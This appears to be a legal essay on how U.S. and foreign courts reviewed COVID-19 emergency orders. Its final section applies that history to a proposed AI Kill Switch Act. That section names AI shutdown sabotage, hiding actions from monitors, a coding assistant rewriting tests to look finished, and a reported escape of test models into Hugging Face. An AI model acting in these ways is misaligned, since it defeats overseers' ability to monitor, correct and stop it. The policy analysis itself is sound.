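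*Palm* came two months after Evers declared an emergency and 16 days before the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to California in *South Bay*, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which judges tolerated emergency orders at first and lost patience later. *State Court Docket Watch* (2020), published by the Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers, calls Wisconsin the only state whose stay-at-home order ended through a judicial decision. It also notes that the ruling did not depend on a constitutional claim or on individual liberty. A court that finds a gap in an agency's authority has no particular reason to wait until later in an emergency to rule against the agency.

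The Wisconsin court was also less concerned than Kavanaugh about an orderly ending. Its ruling took effect at once, although the legislature had asked for a delay of at least six days if it won, to avoid confusion. Roggensack wrote separately that she would have postponed enforcement until May 20, giving the department a week to write an emergency rule.

### Limits of 28 and 60 days

*Palm* concerned an agency's powers. Governors in Michigan and Wisconsin later lost cases over how long their own emergency declarations could last. State law limited the declarations to a fixed number of days unless the legislature extended them.

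Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency on March 10, 2020. Under the state's Emergency Management Act of 1976, a governor must end a declared emergency after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approve an extension. The legislature approved one through April 30 but refused to go further. That day, Whitmer formally ended the emergency and almost immediately declared it again, citing the same pandemic.

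Medical providers who could not perform non-urgent procedures and a patient who wanted knee surgery sued in federal court. The federal judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the state's laws, and it answered on October 2 in *In re Certified Questions*. All seven justices agreed that Whitmer had no authority under the 1976 act after April 30. The 28-day limit would mean nothing if a governor could end an emergency and immediately redeclare it. Whitmer had also relied on a 1945 emergency law that had no time limit, but the court held, by four votes to three, that this law unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to the governor.

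Within days of the decision, Michigan's health department reissued rules on masks and gatherings under the public health code, a separate statute that the court had not considered. A government that loses in court over one statute can sometimes keep much the same policy under another.

Like Whitmer, Evers redeclared an emergency, but with longer gaps and new explanations. His first declaration expired on May 11, 2020, after the 60 days Wisconsin law allows, and the legislature did not extend it. He declared a new COVID-19 emergency on July 30, another on September 22, and more after that. Each time he cited changing pandemic conditions, according to a summary by the Wisconsin Legislature (2021). Legislators revoked the declaration then in effect on February 4, 2021, and Evers issued a new one later that day.

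Jeré Fabick, a Wisconsin taxpayer, had already challenged the July and September declarations. He could sue because the state had spent taxpayers' money to deploy the National Guard under them. He did not claim that Evers had closed his business or stopped him from worshipping.

On March 31, 2021, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *Fabick v. Evers*, again by four votes to three, that the successive emergencies were unlawful. Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote that the legislature may end an emergency, or refuse to extend it, even while the danger continues. A governor therefore could not use a new declaration to restart the 60 days for the same public health emergency. *State Supreme Court Ends Evers' Never-Ending Emergency Orders*, from the MacIver Institute, a conservative Wisconsin think tank, quotes Hagedorn's remark that "modest updates" to a declaration's preamble cannot avoid a statutory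 limit.

Hagedorn had dissented in *Palm*, so he did not vote against every pandemic measure. He wrote in *Fabick* that the court had to decide whether Evers had acted lawfully, not wisely. Three justices thought Evers had acted lawfully.

Holmes's approach in *Chastleton* and Alito's in *Calvary Chapel* required judges to assess the emergency or how officials had handled it. The Michigan and Wisconsin justices did not have to do either, because legislators had already decided who could continue an emergency after the deadline. The justices could therefore accept that COVID-19 was still dangerous and that the governors were doing their best.

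Legislative approval also helps explain why repeated renewal succeeded in New York in 1945 but failed in Michigan and Wisconsin. New York's legislators had studied the mortgage moratorium and voted to renew it. Whitmer and Evers renewed their own emergency powers after legislators had declined to extend them. A court that respects elected lawmakers can uphold the New York law and strike down the later declarations without changing its view of emergencies.

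A fixed limit is easier for judges to apply than Alito's standard, but it applies regardless of the state of the epidemic. Evers may have been right that each new wave created different problems, but under Wisconsin's statute he still had to persuade legislators of that, and they could end the emergency by doing nothing. Several states later rewrote their emergency laws to give legislators more control.

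Even a clear deadline did not produce quick relief. The Wisconsin court heard argument in *Fabick* on November 16, 2020, and ruled 135 days later, longer than two full 60-day declarations. By then Evers had kept Wisconsin under successive emergencies for eight months, about four times the statutory limit. The September declaration had expired, but the court decided the case anyway, partly because 60 days leaves little time to complete an appeal. If mootness rules were applied strictly, a governor could break the limit repeatedly without ever losing in court.

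### Title 42 and an order without a deadline

The Title 42 border policy lasted longer than any of these measures. On March 20, 2020, the CDC used another provision of the 1944 act, found in Title 42 of the federal code, to suspend the entry of many migrants who lacked valid documents. Border officials could then expel them without giving them the usual chance to seek asylum. Congress had let the agency suspend entry for as long as it considered necessary.

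Migrant families challenged their expulsions in *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*. In March 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could probably continue to expel them, but not to places where they would face persecution or torture, because other statutes protected them from that. Judge Justin Walker, who wrote the opinion, had protected Louisville's drive-in Easter service in 2020, before he joined the appeals court.

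Walker called the CDC's order in some respects "a relic from an era with no vaccines", when tests and treatments were scarce, and noted that the government had offered no testimony from CDC officials that the policy still worked. But he said this while weighing the harm to each side, as Kavanaugh had when he considered the eviction ban's end date. The order's age weakened the government's case against an injunction, but it did not shorten the underlying power, which Congress had given no deadline. Most expulsions could continue.

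The CDC then tried to end the policy in May 2022, but a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the change because the agency had not first asked for public comment. The ruling kept an emergency policy in force after the agency had decided it was no longer necessary, whereas a similar failure to follow rulemaking procedure had ended a stay-at-home order in Wisconsin.

Another federal judge found the policy unlawful that November. Arizona and other states asked to join the case to defend it, and on December 27 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the policy in force while it considered whether they could. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. He thought the states were worried about the number of border crossings, not about COVID-19, and that courts should not preserve an order made for one emergency to deal with a different one.

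The policy ended on May 11, 2023, along with the federal public health emergency. A week later the Court disposed of the states' case, *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, as moot. Gorsuch wrote in an accompanying statement that since March 2020 Americans may have experienced "the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the peacetime history of this country." His examples included lockdowns, closed churches and the eviction ban. He accepted that emergencies sometimes require decisive executive action, but warned against indefinite rule by emergency order and complained that legislatures had too often stayed silent.

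No other justice joined Gorsuch's statement, and it has no legal force. His historical comparison is hard to accept for a country whose peacetime history includes slavery and legal segregation. His complaint about legislatures fits Congress's inaction on evictions better than Michigan or Wisconsin, where legislators refused extensions.

His narrower point about Title 42 is more persuasive. The policy was 33 months old when the Supreme Court stepped in to preserve it, and the agency that issued it had been trying to end it for most of that year. By then it had supporters who valued it as a way to control migration, and because the statute set no deadline, they did not need to win a vote in Congress to keep it.

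## Did time, a new justice or the kind of right change the outcomes?

Churches challenging limits on worship lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in May and July 2020, then won in November 2020 and in February and April 2021. The justices seem to have steadily lost patience. Reason's explanation for the early losses, a natural one, is that judges were as afraid of the virus as everyone else and did not want to interfere with measures that elected officials thought necessary. On this account, judges demanded more of officials as they learned more about the virus.

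But other things changed over the same period. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died on September 18, 2020, and Amy Coney Barrett took her seat in late October. Some states put harsher limits on worship than they had in the spring. Challengers also claimed different rights, and courts treated pastors who wanted to hold services quite differently from gym owners who wanted to open.

The votes and the studies of lower courts suggest that outcomes depended more on who the judges were and whether the order limited worship than on how much time had passed. If time were the main cause, judges should have become stricter with similar orders over the months, whoever had appointed them and whatever right the challenger claimed, but there is little sign of that.

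### How each justice voted

The table shows whether each justice voted to grant the worshippers an injunction or to side with the state. For the second *South Bay* ruling, it covers only the votes on California's ban on indoor worship.

| Justice | *South Bay* (first), May 2020 | *Calvary Chapel*, July 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese*, Nov. 2020 | *South Bay* (second), Feb. 2021 | *Tandon*, April 2021 |
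|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers |
| Alito | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers |
| Gorsuch | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers |
| Kavanaugh | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers |
| Roberts | State | State | State | Worshippers | State |
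| Breyer | State | State | State | State | State |
| Sotomayor | State | State | State | State | State |
| Kagan | State | State | State | State | State |
| Ginsburg | State | State | – | – | – |
| Barrett | – | – | Worshippers | Worshippers | Worshippers |
| **Worshippers–State** | **4–5** | **4–5** | **5–4** | **6–3** | **5–4** |

Eight justices took part in all five rulings, and seven of them never changed sides. Canopy Forum's *Restricting Public Worship During Covid* (2022) observes that all the justices except Chief Justice John Roberts divided by the party of the president who appointed them. Roberts, a Republican appointee, usually voted with the states.

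Replacing Ginsburg with Barrett was enough to flip the majority. If Ginsburg had still been on the Court in November 2020 and had voted as she did in May and July, New York would have won five to four, and California would have won *Tandon* by the same margin. It seems safe to assume she would not have changed her mind, since Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, who had voted with her both times, sided with the states throughout. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (Adler, Parmet and colleagues, 2024) also dates the change in the Court's approach to Barrett's arrival.

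It is harder to say what Barrett would have done in May 2020. Her vote would have given South Bay its injunction if she had taken the view she took in November. But in the third month of the pandemic, she might have found Roberts's point about medical uncertainty persuasive. The worshippers needed her vote to win in November and April, but the passage of time may also have affected how she voted.

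Not every victory depended on Barrett. Roberts voted against California's ban on indoor worship, so it would have fallen five to four even with Ginsburg on the Court. The same is probably true of Santa Clara County's ban in *Gateway City*, where only Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan noted dissents. Roberts also had doubts about New York's caps, and he might have been the fifth vote against them without Barrett if Governor Andrew Cuomo had kept them in force.

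So a Court with Ginsburg would probably still have stopped states from closing churches entirely. It would have been much less likely to adopt *Tandon*'s rule that treating even one comparable secular activity better than religious exercise triggers strict scrutiny, because Roberts and the three Democratic appointees voted against the injunction in that case.

### Why Roberts voted against California once

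Roberts is the only justice in the table who changed sides, so his February 2021 vote is the best place to look for an effect of time. Eight months had passed since he deferred to California in the first *South Bay* ruling. California had also gone from capping indoor worship to banning it in most of the state.

The harsher rule is the better explanation. The February order blocked a ban that California had not been defending in May 2020, but it let the state keep a 25 percent cap like the one Roberts had accepted then. Roberts agreed with both parts, so he gave much the same answer about much the same cap eight months apart, in challenges brought by the same church.

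Roberts's later vote in *Tandon* also fits this reading. He sided with California again, nine weeks after the second *South Bay* ruling. A judge who was losing patience would not usually become more deferential two months later. *Tandon* is imperfect evidence, because Roberts gave no reasons and a limit on gatherings in private homes differs from a limit on churches. Still, his votes match the severity of the restrictions better than they match the passage of time.

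Time may have mattered in a way we can't see from the votes. Roberts never had to rule on a complete ban on indoor worship in the spring of 2020, when many states had one. He might have tolerated a ban for a few weeks then and rejected the same ban the following winter, though nothing in his February opinion suggests this.

Kavanaugh's votes on the 25 percent cap are even harder to explain by time. In May 2020 he voted to block it because California had not put a similar cap on offices, shops and restaurants. In February 2021, when the emergency had gone on much longer, he voted to let the state keep it. By then most shops had a 25 percent cap too, so the state was treating churches and businesses more alike.

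This suggests that time affected the outcomes indirectly. States change their rules as an emergency goes on, which changes the comparisons judges make. A state's case gets weaker if it reopens shops before churches and stronger if it puts shops under the same cap as churches. Someone who looked only at the dates could mistake the weakening for a judge's fading patience and would have trouble explaining why a state's case got stronger.

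### What the studies of lower courts can show

The Supreme Court decided only a handful of these cases, and the same nine or ten justices cast all the votes. Lower courts issued far more rulings. Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet examined a large group of them in a 2024 *Health Affairs* paper.

Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) examines federal and state decisions from March 2020 to March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim against a COVID-19 order. It reports that 112 of more than 1,000 lawsuits succeeded. Most of the winners relied on religious liberty or argued that an official or agency had exceeded the authority granted by a legislature.

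The paper's conclusion, quoted in the health law blog post *New Study Confirms Public Health Policy and Tools Were Weakened by Judicial Decisions* (2024), describes "profound instability" in how courts analyzed challenges to public health powers. It also calls the decisions surprising departures from earlier case law, especially on religious liberty and statutory authority. The three researchers are well placed to judge this because they read the courts' reasoning in all 112 decisions, but their judgment is about how the challengers won and doesn't measure how often they won.

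To calculate a success rate from a sample of victories, a researcher also needs the defeats, counted in the same way. Dividing 112 by 1,000 gives about 11 percent, but this is only a rough guide, because the number of lawsuits is a minimum and one lawsuit can lead to several decisions.

For the same reason, the sample can't show whether deference faded. If challengers won 5 of 50 cases in one quarter and 15 of 150 in the next, their victories would triple but their success rate would stay at 10 percent. Without the number of defeats in each quarter, a rise in victories could mean that judges deferred less or only that they decided more cases.

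Mello thinks courts should expect more of officials over time. She told Stanford Health Policy that "as an emergency wears on and more is learned about the pathogen," it is reasonable to require a clear, sound evidentiary basis for orders that burden liberty. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in *Calvary Chapel*, though Mello has criticized many of the rulings for churches. Her sample does not show whether courts did expect more as the pandemic went on.

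*Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts* (Mok and Posner, 2022) examined federal cases from the start of the pandemic to January 27, 2022, in which challengers claimed that an order violated their civil liberties. It excluded religious claims. Governments lost 14.2 percent of the cases.

Comparing two versions of *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts* gives a rough test of whether governments lost more often as time passed. Posner reported in his summary of the earlier version that governments had lost 13.7 percent of the cases up to June 29, 2021. Seven more months of rulings raised the overall figure by only half a percentage point.

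The overall figure combines old and new cases, so the rate among the new cases could have risen by more than that. If the later version added 25 percent more cases, governments would have lost about 16 percent of the new ones. That would be a small increase, and new kinds of disputes could account for it, since the later version also found that judges split over federal vaccine mandates and eviction bans. The calculation assumes that Mok and Posner kept their earlier cases and classified them the same way. It also doesn't measure changes within the first fifteen months, including the autumn of 2020.

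Even so, the small change is evidence against a general collapse of deference. Outside religion, federal judges were still siding with governments about six times out of seven when the data ended, almost two years into the pandemic.

Mok and Posner found a clearer pattern in the governments' defeats. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were more likely to side with challengers who claimed gun or property rights, while judges appointed by Democrats were more likely to protect abortion rights. Each group was less deferential when an order touched a right its party tends to favor, so neither was deferential or skeptical in every kind of case. In the Texas abortion dispute of April 2020, it was liberals who complained that judges had deferred too much.

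The division was starker in religious cases. In *Free Exercise Partisanship*, Rothschild (2022) surveyed federal decisions on pandemic bans on religious gatherings, drawn from a dataset of free exercise cases from 2016 to 2021. No Democratic appointees sided with the religious plaintiffs, while 66 percent of Republican appointees did, including 82 percent of those appointed by Donald Trump.

The zero is useful for testing the effect of time, because if a long emergency makes judges in general less patient, at least a few Democratic appointees should have lost patience too. But Rothschild's percentages group rulings by who appointed the judge, not by date, so they cannot show whether Republican appointees became more favorable to churches over the year. They also can't separate the effect of a judge's politics from the effect of the facts of the case, because judges in different states heard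 challenges to different orders.

Rothschild also found that judges had started to divide along party lines in free exercise cases before the pandemic. He thinks the law's ambiguity made this possible. If the law does not specify which activities are comparable to worship, judges have to decide, and those who value religious exemptions will tend to choose different comparisons from those who worry about them. Judges had to make this choice much more often during the pandemic.

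None of these studies isolates the effect of elapsed time. To do that, a researcher would have to compare rulings from different stages of the pandemic by similar judges on similar orders and claims. This would be difficult because the disputes changed. In 2020 most concerned closures and limits on gatherings, while mask and vaccine mandates became more prominent in 2021. If challengers won less often in the second year, that might only mean that mandates are easier to defend than closures.

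Precedent also makes these causes hard to separate. After November 2020, lower courts had to take account of the Supreme Court's ruling against New York, and after April 2021 they had to follow *Tandon*. A trial judge who refused a church an injunction in June 2020 and granted one in May 2021 may have been obeying a higher court, whatever the judge thought about the length of the emergency. If so, Barrett's appointment affected the decisions of hundreds of lower-court judges as well as those of the Supreme Court.

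### Gyms, restaurants and other businesses

Business owners challenged many of the same orders as churches did, at the same time, and they generally kept losing.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Michigan, treated the two groups differently within a few weeks. On May 9, 2020, in *Roberts v. Neace*, it allowed a Kentucky church to hold indoor services. On June 24, in *League of Independent Fitness Facilities and Trainers v. Whitmer*, it let Michigan keep its gyms closed by suspending a trial judge's order that would have allowed them to open. *Safe at Home?*, a law review article on stay-at-home orders, quotes the appeals court's remark that "a chorus of judicial voices" had reaffirmed the principle of *Jacobson* that year.

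Michigan's gym owners sued later in the emergency than Kentucky's worshippers but got less protection. The different legal tests, rather than timing, can explain this. The Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to Kentucky's ban on worship services and rational basis review to Michigan's closure of gyms. Under the more lenient rational basis test, Governor Gretchen Whitmer needed only a plausible reason for the closure, and a virus could plausibly spread through heavy breathing in an enclosed room.

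A similar contrast appeared within a single lawsuit, *Tandon*, whose plaintiffs included business owners and people who wanted to hold Bible studies at home. On March 30, 2021, the Ninth Circuit turned down both groups, applying rational basis review to the businesses. Ten days later the Supreme Court granted an injunction that protected religious exercise at home. The emergency had lasted equally long for both groups, but only the worshippers' claim triggered strict scrutiny.

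Judge William Stickman's short-lived ruling against Pennsylvania's business closures was one exception. Mok and Posner's finding about property rights suggests that some other Republican appointees had doubts about economic restrictions. But these judges set no precedent for restaurants and gyms like the one *Tandon* set for religious gatherings.

State courts also mostly continued to defer. Adler and colleagues, drawing on more than 1,200 decisions, found that most of these courts still read state public health powers broadly. The supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were exceptions, each holding that officials had exceeded the powers the legislature gave them. Business owners in those states sometimes benefited, but because of a statute, not because judges had decided that running a business deserved stricter protection.

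### Vaccination

Vaccine mandates are the strongest evidence that deference could last. Judges continued to uphold many of them under *Jacobson*, even though they came late in the emergency, when officials had had well over a year to study the virus, and required people to accept a medical procedure. This suggests that courts had not simply grown tired of pandemic rules.

Indiana University required its students to be vaccinated for the autumn 2021 term unless they qualified for a religious or medical exemption. Exempt students had to wear masks and take regular COVID-19 tests. Eight students sued, claiming a right to refuse medical treatment. On August 2, 2021, in *Klaassen v. Trustees of Indiana University*, the Seventh Circuit refused to block the policy while they appealed.

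Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had ruled for Illinois in the *Elim* church case a year earlier, thought the students had a weaker case than Henning Jacobson. Indiana University offered several exemptions, while Massachusetts had offered adults none in 1902. Students who objected could also study somewhere else, but Massachusetts had required its whole population to be vaccinated. The students applied to the Supreme Court, and Barrett, who handles emergency applications from the Seventh Circuit, turned them down on August 12 without referring the request to her colleagues or giving reasons.

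Four months before she refused the Indiana students' request in *Klaassen*, Barrett had voted with the worshippers in *Tandon*. The two decisions are consistent if they depended on the kind of right, because the students did not claim that the university had treated religion worse than a comparable secular activity. The decisions are much harder to reconcile if she had concluded by 2021 that the time for deferring to health rules was over.

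The Ninth Circuit took up *Jacobson* again in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Carvalho*. In 2021, the Los Angeles school district required its employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. It dropped the requirement in 2023, after the lawsuit had reached the appeals court. The challengers argued that *Jacobson* did not apply because the vaccines made the disease less severe but did not stop it from spreading. They said this made the mandate compulsory medical treatment for the employee's own benefit rather than protection for the public.

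In 2024, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel let the challengers pursue this argument. But a larger group of the court's judges reheard the case en banc and ruled for the school district on July 31, 2025. The majority held that *Jacobson* calls for rational basis review. Under that standard, a court asks whether officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccine would protect public health and safety, not whether it actually prevents transmission.

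The challengers' argument has some force, because if a vaccine protects only the person who takes it, the main reason for letting the Cambridge board overrule Jacobson's objections does not apply. But the court was judging what the district could reasonably have believed in 2021, and a vaccine that keeps people out of hospital also leaves more beds for others. That is probably enough to satisfy a lenient test.

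The federal public health emergency had ended more than two years before the ruling. The Ninth Circuit could still defer to the school district because it did not treat *Jacobson* as a special rule for emergencies. Rational basis review, the lenient test it applied, also covers ordinary health laws and does not depend on an emergency. The court agreed on this point with Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had criticized the emergency reading of *Jacobson* in the New York case but accepted that the decision called for rational basis review.

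Not all other courts read *Jacobson* this way. *Police Power in the Time of COVID-19* (2023), a survey of constitutional challenges to state orders, found that judges took three approaches during the pandemic. The disagreement matters most when a challenger claims a right that usually triggers strict scrutiny. If an adult objects to vaccination without claiming such a right, a court can reach the same result whether it treats *Jacobson* as an emergency doctrine or as ordinary rational basis review.

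Vaccine mandates fared worse when a federal agency lacked clear authority to impose them. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court voted six to three to block a rule that would have required large employers to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The same day, it voted five to four to allow a vaccine mandate for workers at health facilities that receive Medicare and Medicaid money.

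Both cases concerned the same disease at the same stage of the pandemic, but the results were opposite because the majorities read the statutes differently. Congress had let the health secretary set conditions to protect patients, and requiring doctors and nurses to be vaccinated fitted that purpose. The workplace safety agency could regulate dangers at work, but the majority in the employers' case thought COVID-19 was a general danger of daily life. Roberts and Kavanaugh voted with the majority in both cases.

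Religious objections to vaccination had mixed results. In October 2021, the Court refused to block Maine's mandate for health workers, even though the mandate allowed medical exemptions. Challengers later used *Tandon* against long-standing vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. Adler and colleagues report that a federal court ordered Mississippi in 2023 to offer religious exemptions because it already offered medical ones, and that a federal judge in Maine let a similar challenge continue. The Second Circuit rejected a challenge to Connecticut's law in 2023 because it did not consider medical and religious exemptions comparable.

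These school requirements were not emergency orders, and some had been in force for decades, so judges who used *Tandon* against them cannot have been reacting to the length of the pandemic. They were applying a rule about religion that began in the pandemic cases and that courts kept using after the restrictions on worship ended.

### Courts in other countries

Foreign courts' rulings can partly test the explanations for the American outcomes. Those courts faced the same virus over the same months, but Barrett's replacement of Ginsburg did not change who sat on them. If they also became less deferential at about the same time, her appointment would look less important.

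Many foreign courts required governments to change their COVID-19 measures in the first months of the pandemic. *Global Judicial Opinions Regarding Government-Issued COVID-19 Mitigation Measures* (Clodfelter, Caron and colleagues, 2022) covers 64 opinions from 23 countries, published between March and August 2020. In 39 of them, from 17 countries, the court required at least one change to the government's measures. Courts required changes in 16 of the 29 opinions on restrictions of movement, such as curfews and quarantines.

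This is not a success rate either. No database contains every country's judgments, so the researchers relied on public sources, and courts may be more likely to publish important defeats than routine dismissals. Some of the changes also required governments to do more, as when Guatemala's constitutional court ordered the state to buy protective equipment for health workers. But the opinions do show that not all judges deferred to governments in the first six months, even though the disease was new and frightening.

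Some of these early rulings were about how long emergency powers could last. Ecuador's constitutional court warned the government that it would not approve another emergency declaration based on the same facts as two earlier ones, and that it expected the government to deal with COVID-19 through ordinary policies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Fabick*, but only in the second year of the pandemic, and it relied partly on a 60-day limit.

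Several later rulings in Europe concerned restrictions like those in the American cases.

| Date | Court | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2020 | Germany, Federal Constitutional Court | Ban on services over Easter | Left in force |
| April 29, 2020 | Germany, Federal Constitutional Court | Ban on services during Ramadan | Exceptions required |
| May 18, 2020 | France, Conseil d'État | General ban on gatherings for worship | Government told to lift it |
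| November 7, 2020 | France, Conseil d'État | Ban on most services in the second lockdown | Left in force |
| November 29, 2020 | France, Conseil d'État | Cap of 30 people at services | Government told to revise it |
| December 1, 2020 | England, Court of Appeal | First national lockdown | Upheld |
| March 24, 2021 | Scotland, Court of Session | Closure of places of worship | Unlawful |
| November 2021 | Germany, Federal Constitutional Court | School closures | Upheld |

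The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, shifted back and forth on limits to worship during 2020. In May, as France was leaving its first lockdown, an urgent-applications judge told the government to lift its general ban on gatherings in places of worship because milder measures were available. In early November, when infections were high and a second lockdown had just begun, the court left a new ban on most services in place. Three weeks later, it ordered the government to revise a cap of 30 worshippers per building.

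The 30-person cap resembled New York's caps of 10 and 25. It applied to a village chapel and a cathedral alike, and no other permitted activity in France had a fixed limit that ignored the size of the building. Shops, for example, could admit one customer for every eight square meters. The court ruled on November 29, four days after the U.S. Supreme Court had blocked New York's caps.

That coincidence weakens the idea that judges would reject a flat cap only after a change in their court's membership. French judges found one disproportionate under a different legal system, without a new majority and without *Tandon*'s rule about comparable activities. Roberts's doubts about New York's caps also weaken that idea. The French rulings are weaker support for the idea that judges lose patience over time, because the French court had been stricter with the government in May than in early November.

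British judges were also more protective of worship than of general freedom from lockdown. Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged England's first lockdown. One of his arguments, according to Brodies' *Pandemic cases being pursued against public authorities England and Scotland*, was that the regulations went beyond the powers in public health legislation. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had the power to make them. It refused to consider most of his other arguments, partly because the government had by then replaced the regulations.

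In Scotland, church leaders challenged the January 2021 closure of places of worship. Lord Braid, the judge in *Philip v. Scottish Ministers*, ruled for them on March 24, when the government was already about to let churches reopen. He accepted that the government could restrict worship to protect health, but held that it had not justified complete closure when less restrictive measures might have been enough.

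*Philip* came a year into the pandemic, so it is consistent with fading deference. But it also concerned a complete ban on communal worship, as the second *South Bay* ruling had seven weeks earlier. Lord Braid and Roberts both left room for limits on attendance but rejected a total ban. The Scottish case, like Roberts's vote, therefore can't show whether the date or the severity of the rule mattered more.

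The best evidence that time can directly affect a judge's reasoning comes from Germany. On April 10, 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend a ban on church services in the state of Hesse over Easter. It called the ban a very serious interference with religious freedom, but accepted it partly because it would expire on April 19. The court added that each time officials extended the ban, they would have to examine strictly whether it was still proportionate.

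Nineteen days later the same court considered a ban that prevented a Muslim association from holding Friday prayers during Ramadan. Clodfelter and colleagues report that the court accepted that services posed a risk but objected to an absolute ban because it ignored differences in location and manner of worship. The court required the authorities to consider exceptions case by case. The two disputes also involved different states and different plans for services, so time may not be the only reason the outcomes differed. But the court had said in advance that a longer ban would need a better justification.

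Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did not become skeptical of pandemic measures in general. According to *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, the court's annual report of March 2021 listed 880 proceedings related to the virus. The court rejected many of them on formal grounds or because the danger to life and health outweighed the restrictions on liberty. It upheld school closures in November 2021, more than a year and a half after it had told officials to justify each extension.

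## How courts might review an order to halt AI systems

Most judges would see a company ordered to shut down an AI system as more like the gym owners who challenged COVID-19 orders than the pastors who did. The company might lose a lot of money, but it would not obviously have a right that triggers strict scrutiny. Gym owners mostly lost their cases, partly because governors could rely on broad disaster statutes. Congress has passed no such statute for AI, so a company's best argument would often be that the official had no power to issue the order. In July 2026, two members of the House proposed creating that power.

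### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. The draft on Lieu's website, dated July 13, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems.

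The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means an AI system has done at least one of these things:

1. It sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
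3. It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Incidents during structured testing do not count. The draft's main example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

The secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to warn its users and preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

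The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and at the maximum rate a company would owe $500 million in 25 days.

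Judges can check whether this trigger has been met more easily than they can check a forecast. Whether a system has caused $100 million in damage is a question about the past, and in 1924 Justice Holmes was comfortable with courts answering such questions about rents. But a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any harm. A coding assistant that rewrote a test to make its own work look finished might qualify. The company would then have trouble denying that an incident had occurred and would have to argue that a shutdown was disproportionate.

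The draft sets no end date for an order or for the power itself, and it does not require orders to be renewed. It also sets no standard of review, so the D.C. Circuit would probably use the usual test for federal agencies, under which judges set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. They ask whether the agency had evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and explained its choice. This test is harder to satisfy than rational basis review, because an agency has to defend the reasons it actually had, but much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

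The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will have to wait for the next Congress.

British legislators have proposed a comparable power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a company challenging an order would mainly have to argue that the minister had exceeded the powers in the act or used them unreasonably. Simon Dolan's failed challenge to England's lockdown suggests that such a case would be hard to win if the act were clearly worded.

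### Training runs and internal tests

The Kill Switch Act targets AI systems that companies already offer to others. The orders it lists would stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users or shut it down. A model still in training has no outside users and has earned nothing. Read literally, the revenue test might even exclude a newly released model, because it earned no money the year before. The government could reply that the test covers a company's AI systems as a group. The secretary could also revise the definitions, which the draft requires the department to update every year.

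To stop a training run, the government would probably argue that the orders listed in the draft Kill Switch Act are only examples, since the draft says an order "may include" them. The CDC lost a similar argument about the words "other measures" in the eviction case because the Supreme Court read those words in light of the rest of the list. Every order listed in the draft limits the use of a finished system, so a judge who read the list the same way would probably not let the secretary stop a company from building its next system.

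This gap matters because a breach that began in a test prompted the bill. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims the bill addresses the problems this incident caused. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

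The government could reasonably argue that the testing exemption no longer applies once a system escapes, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But that argument wouldn't help if the bill doesn't cover unreleased models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The sponsors' other example is an order the government did issue. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce withdrew the restriction on June 30.

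Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a government letter that gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time.

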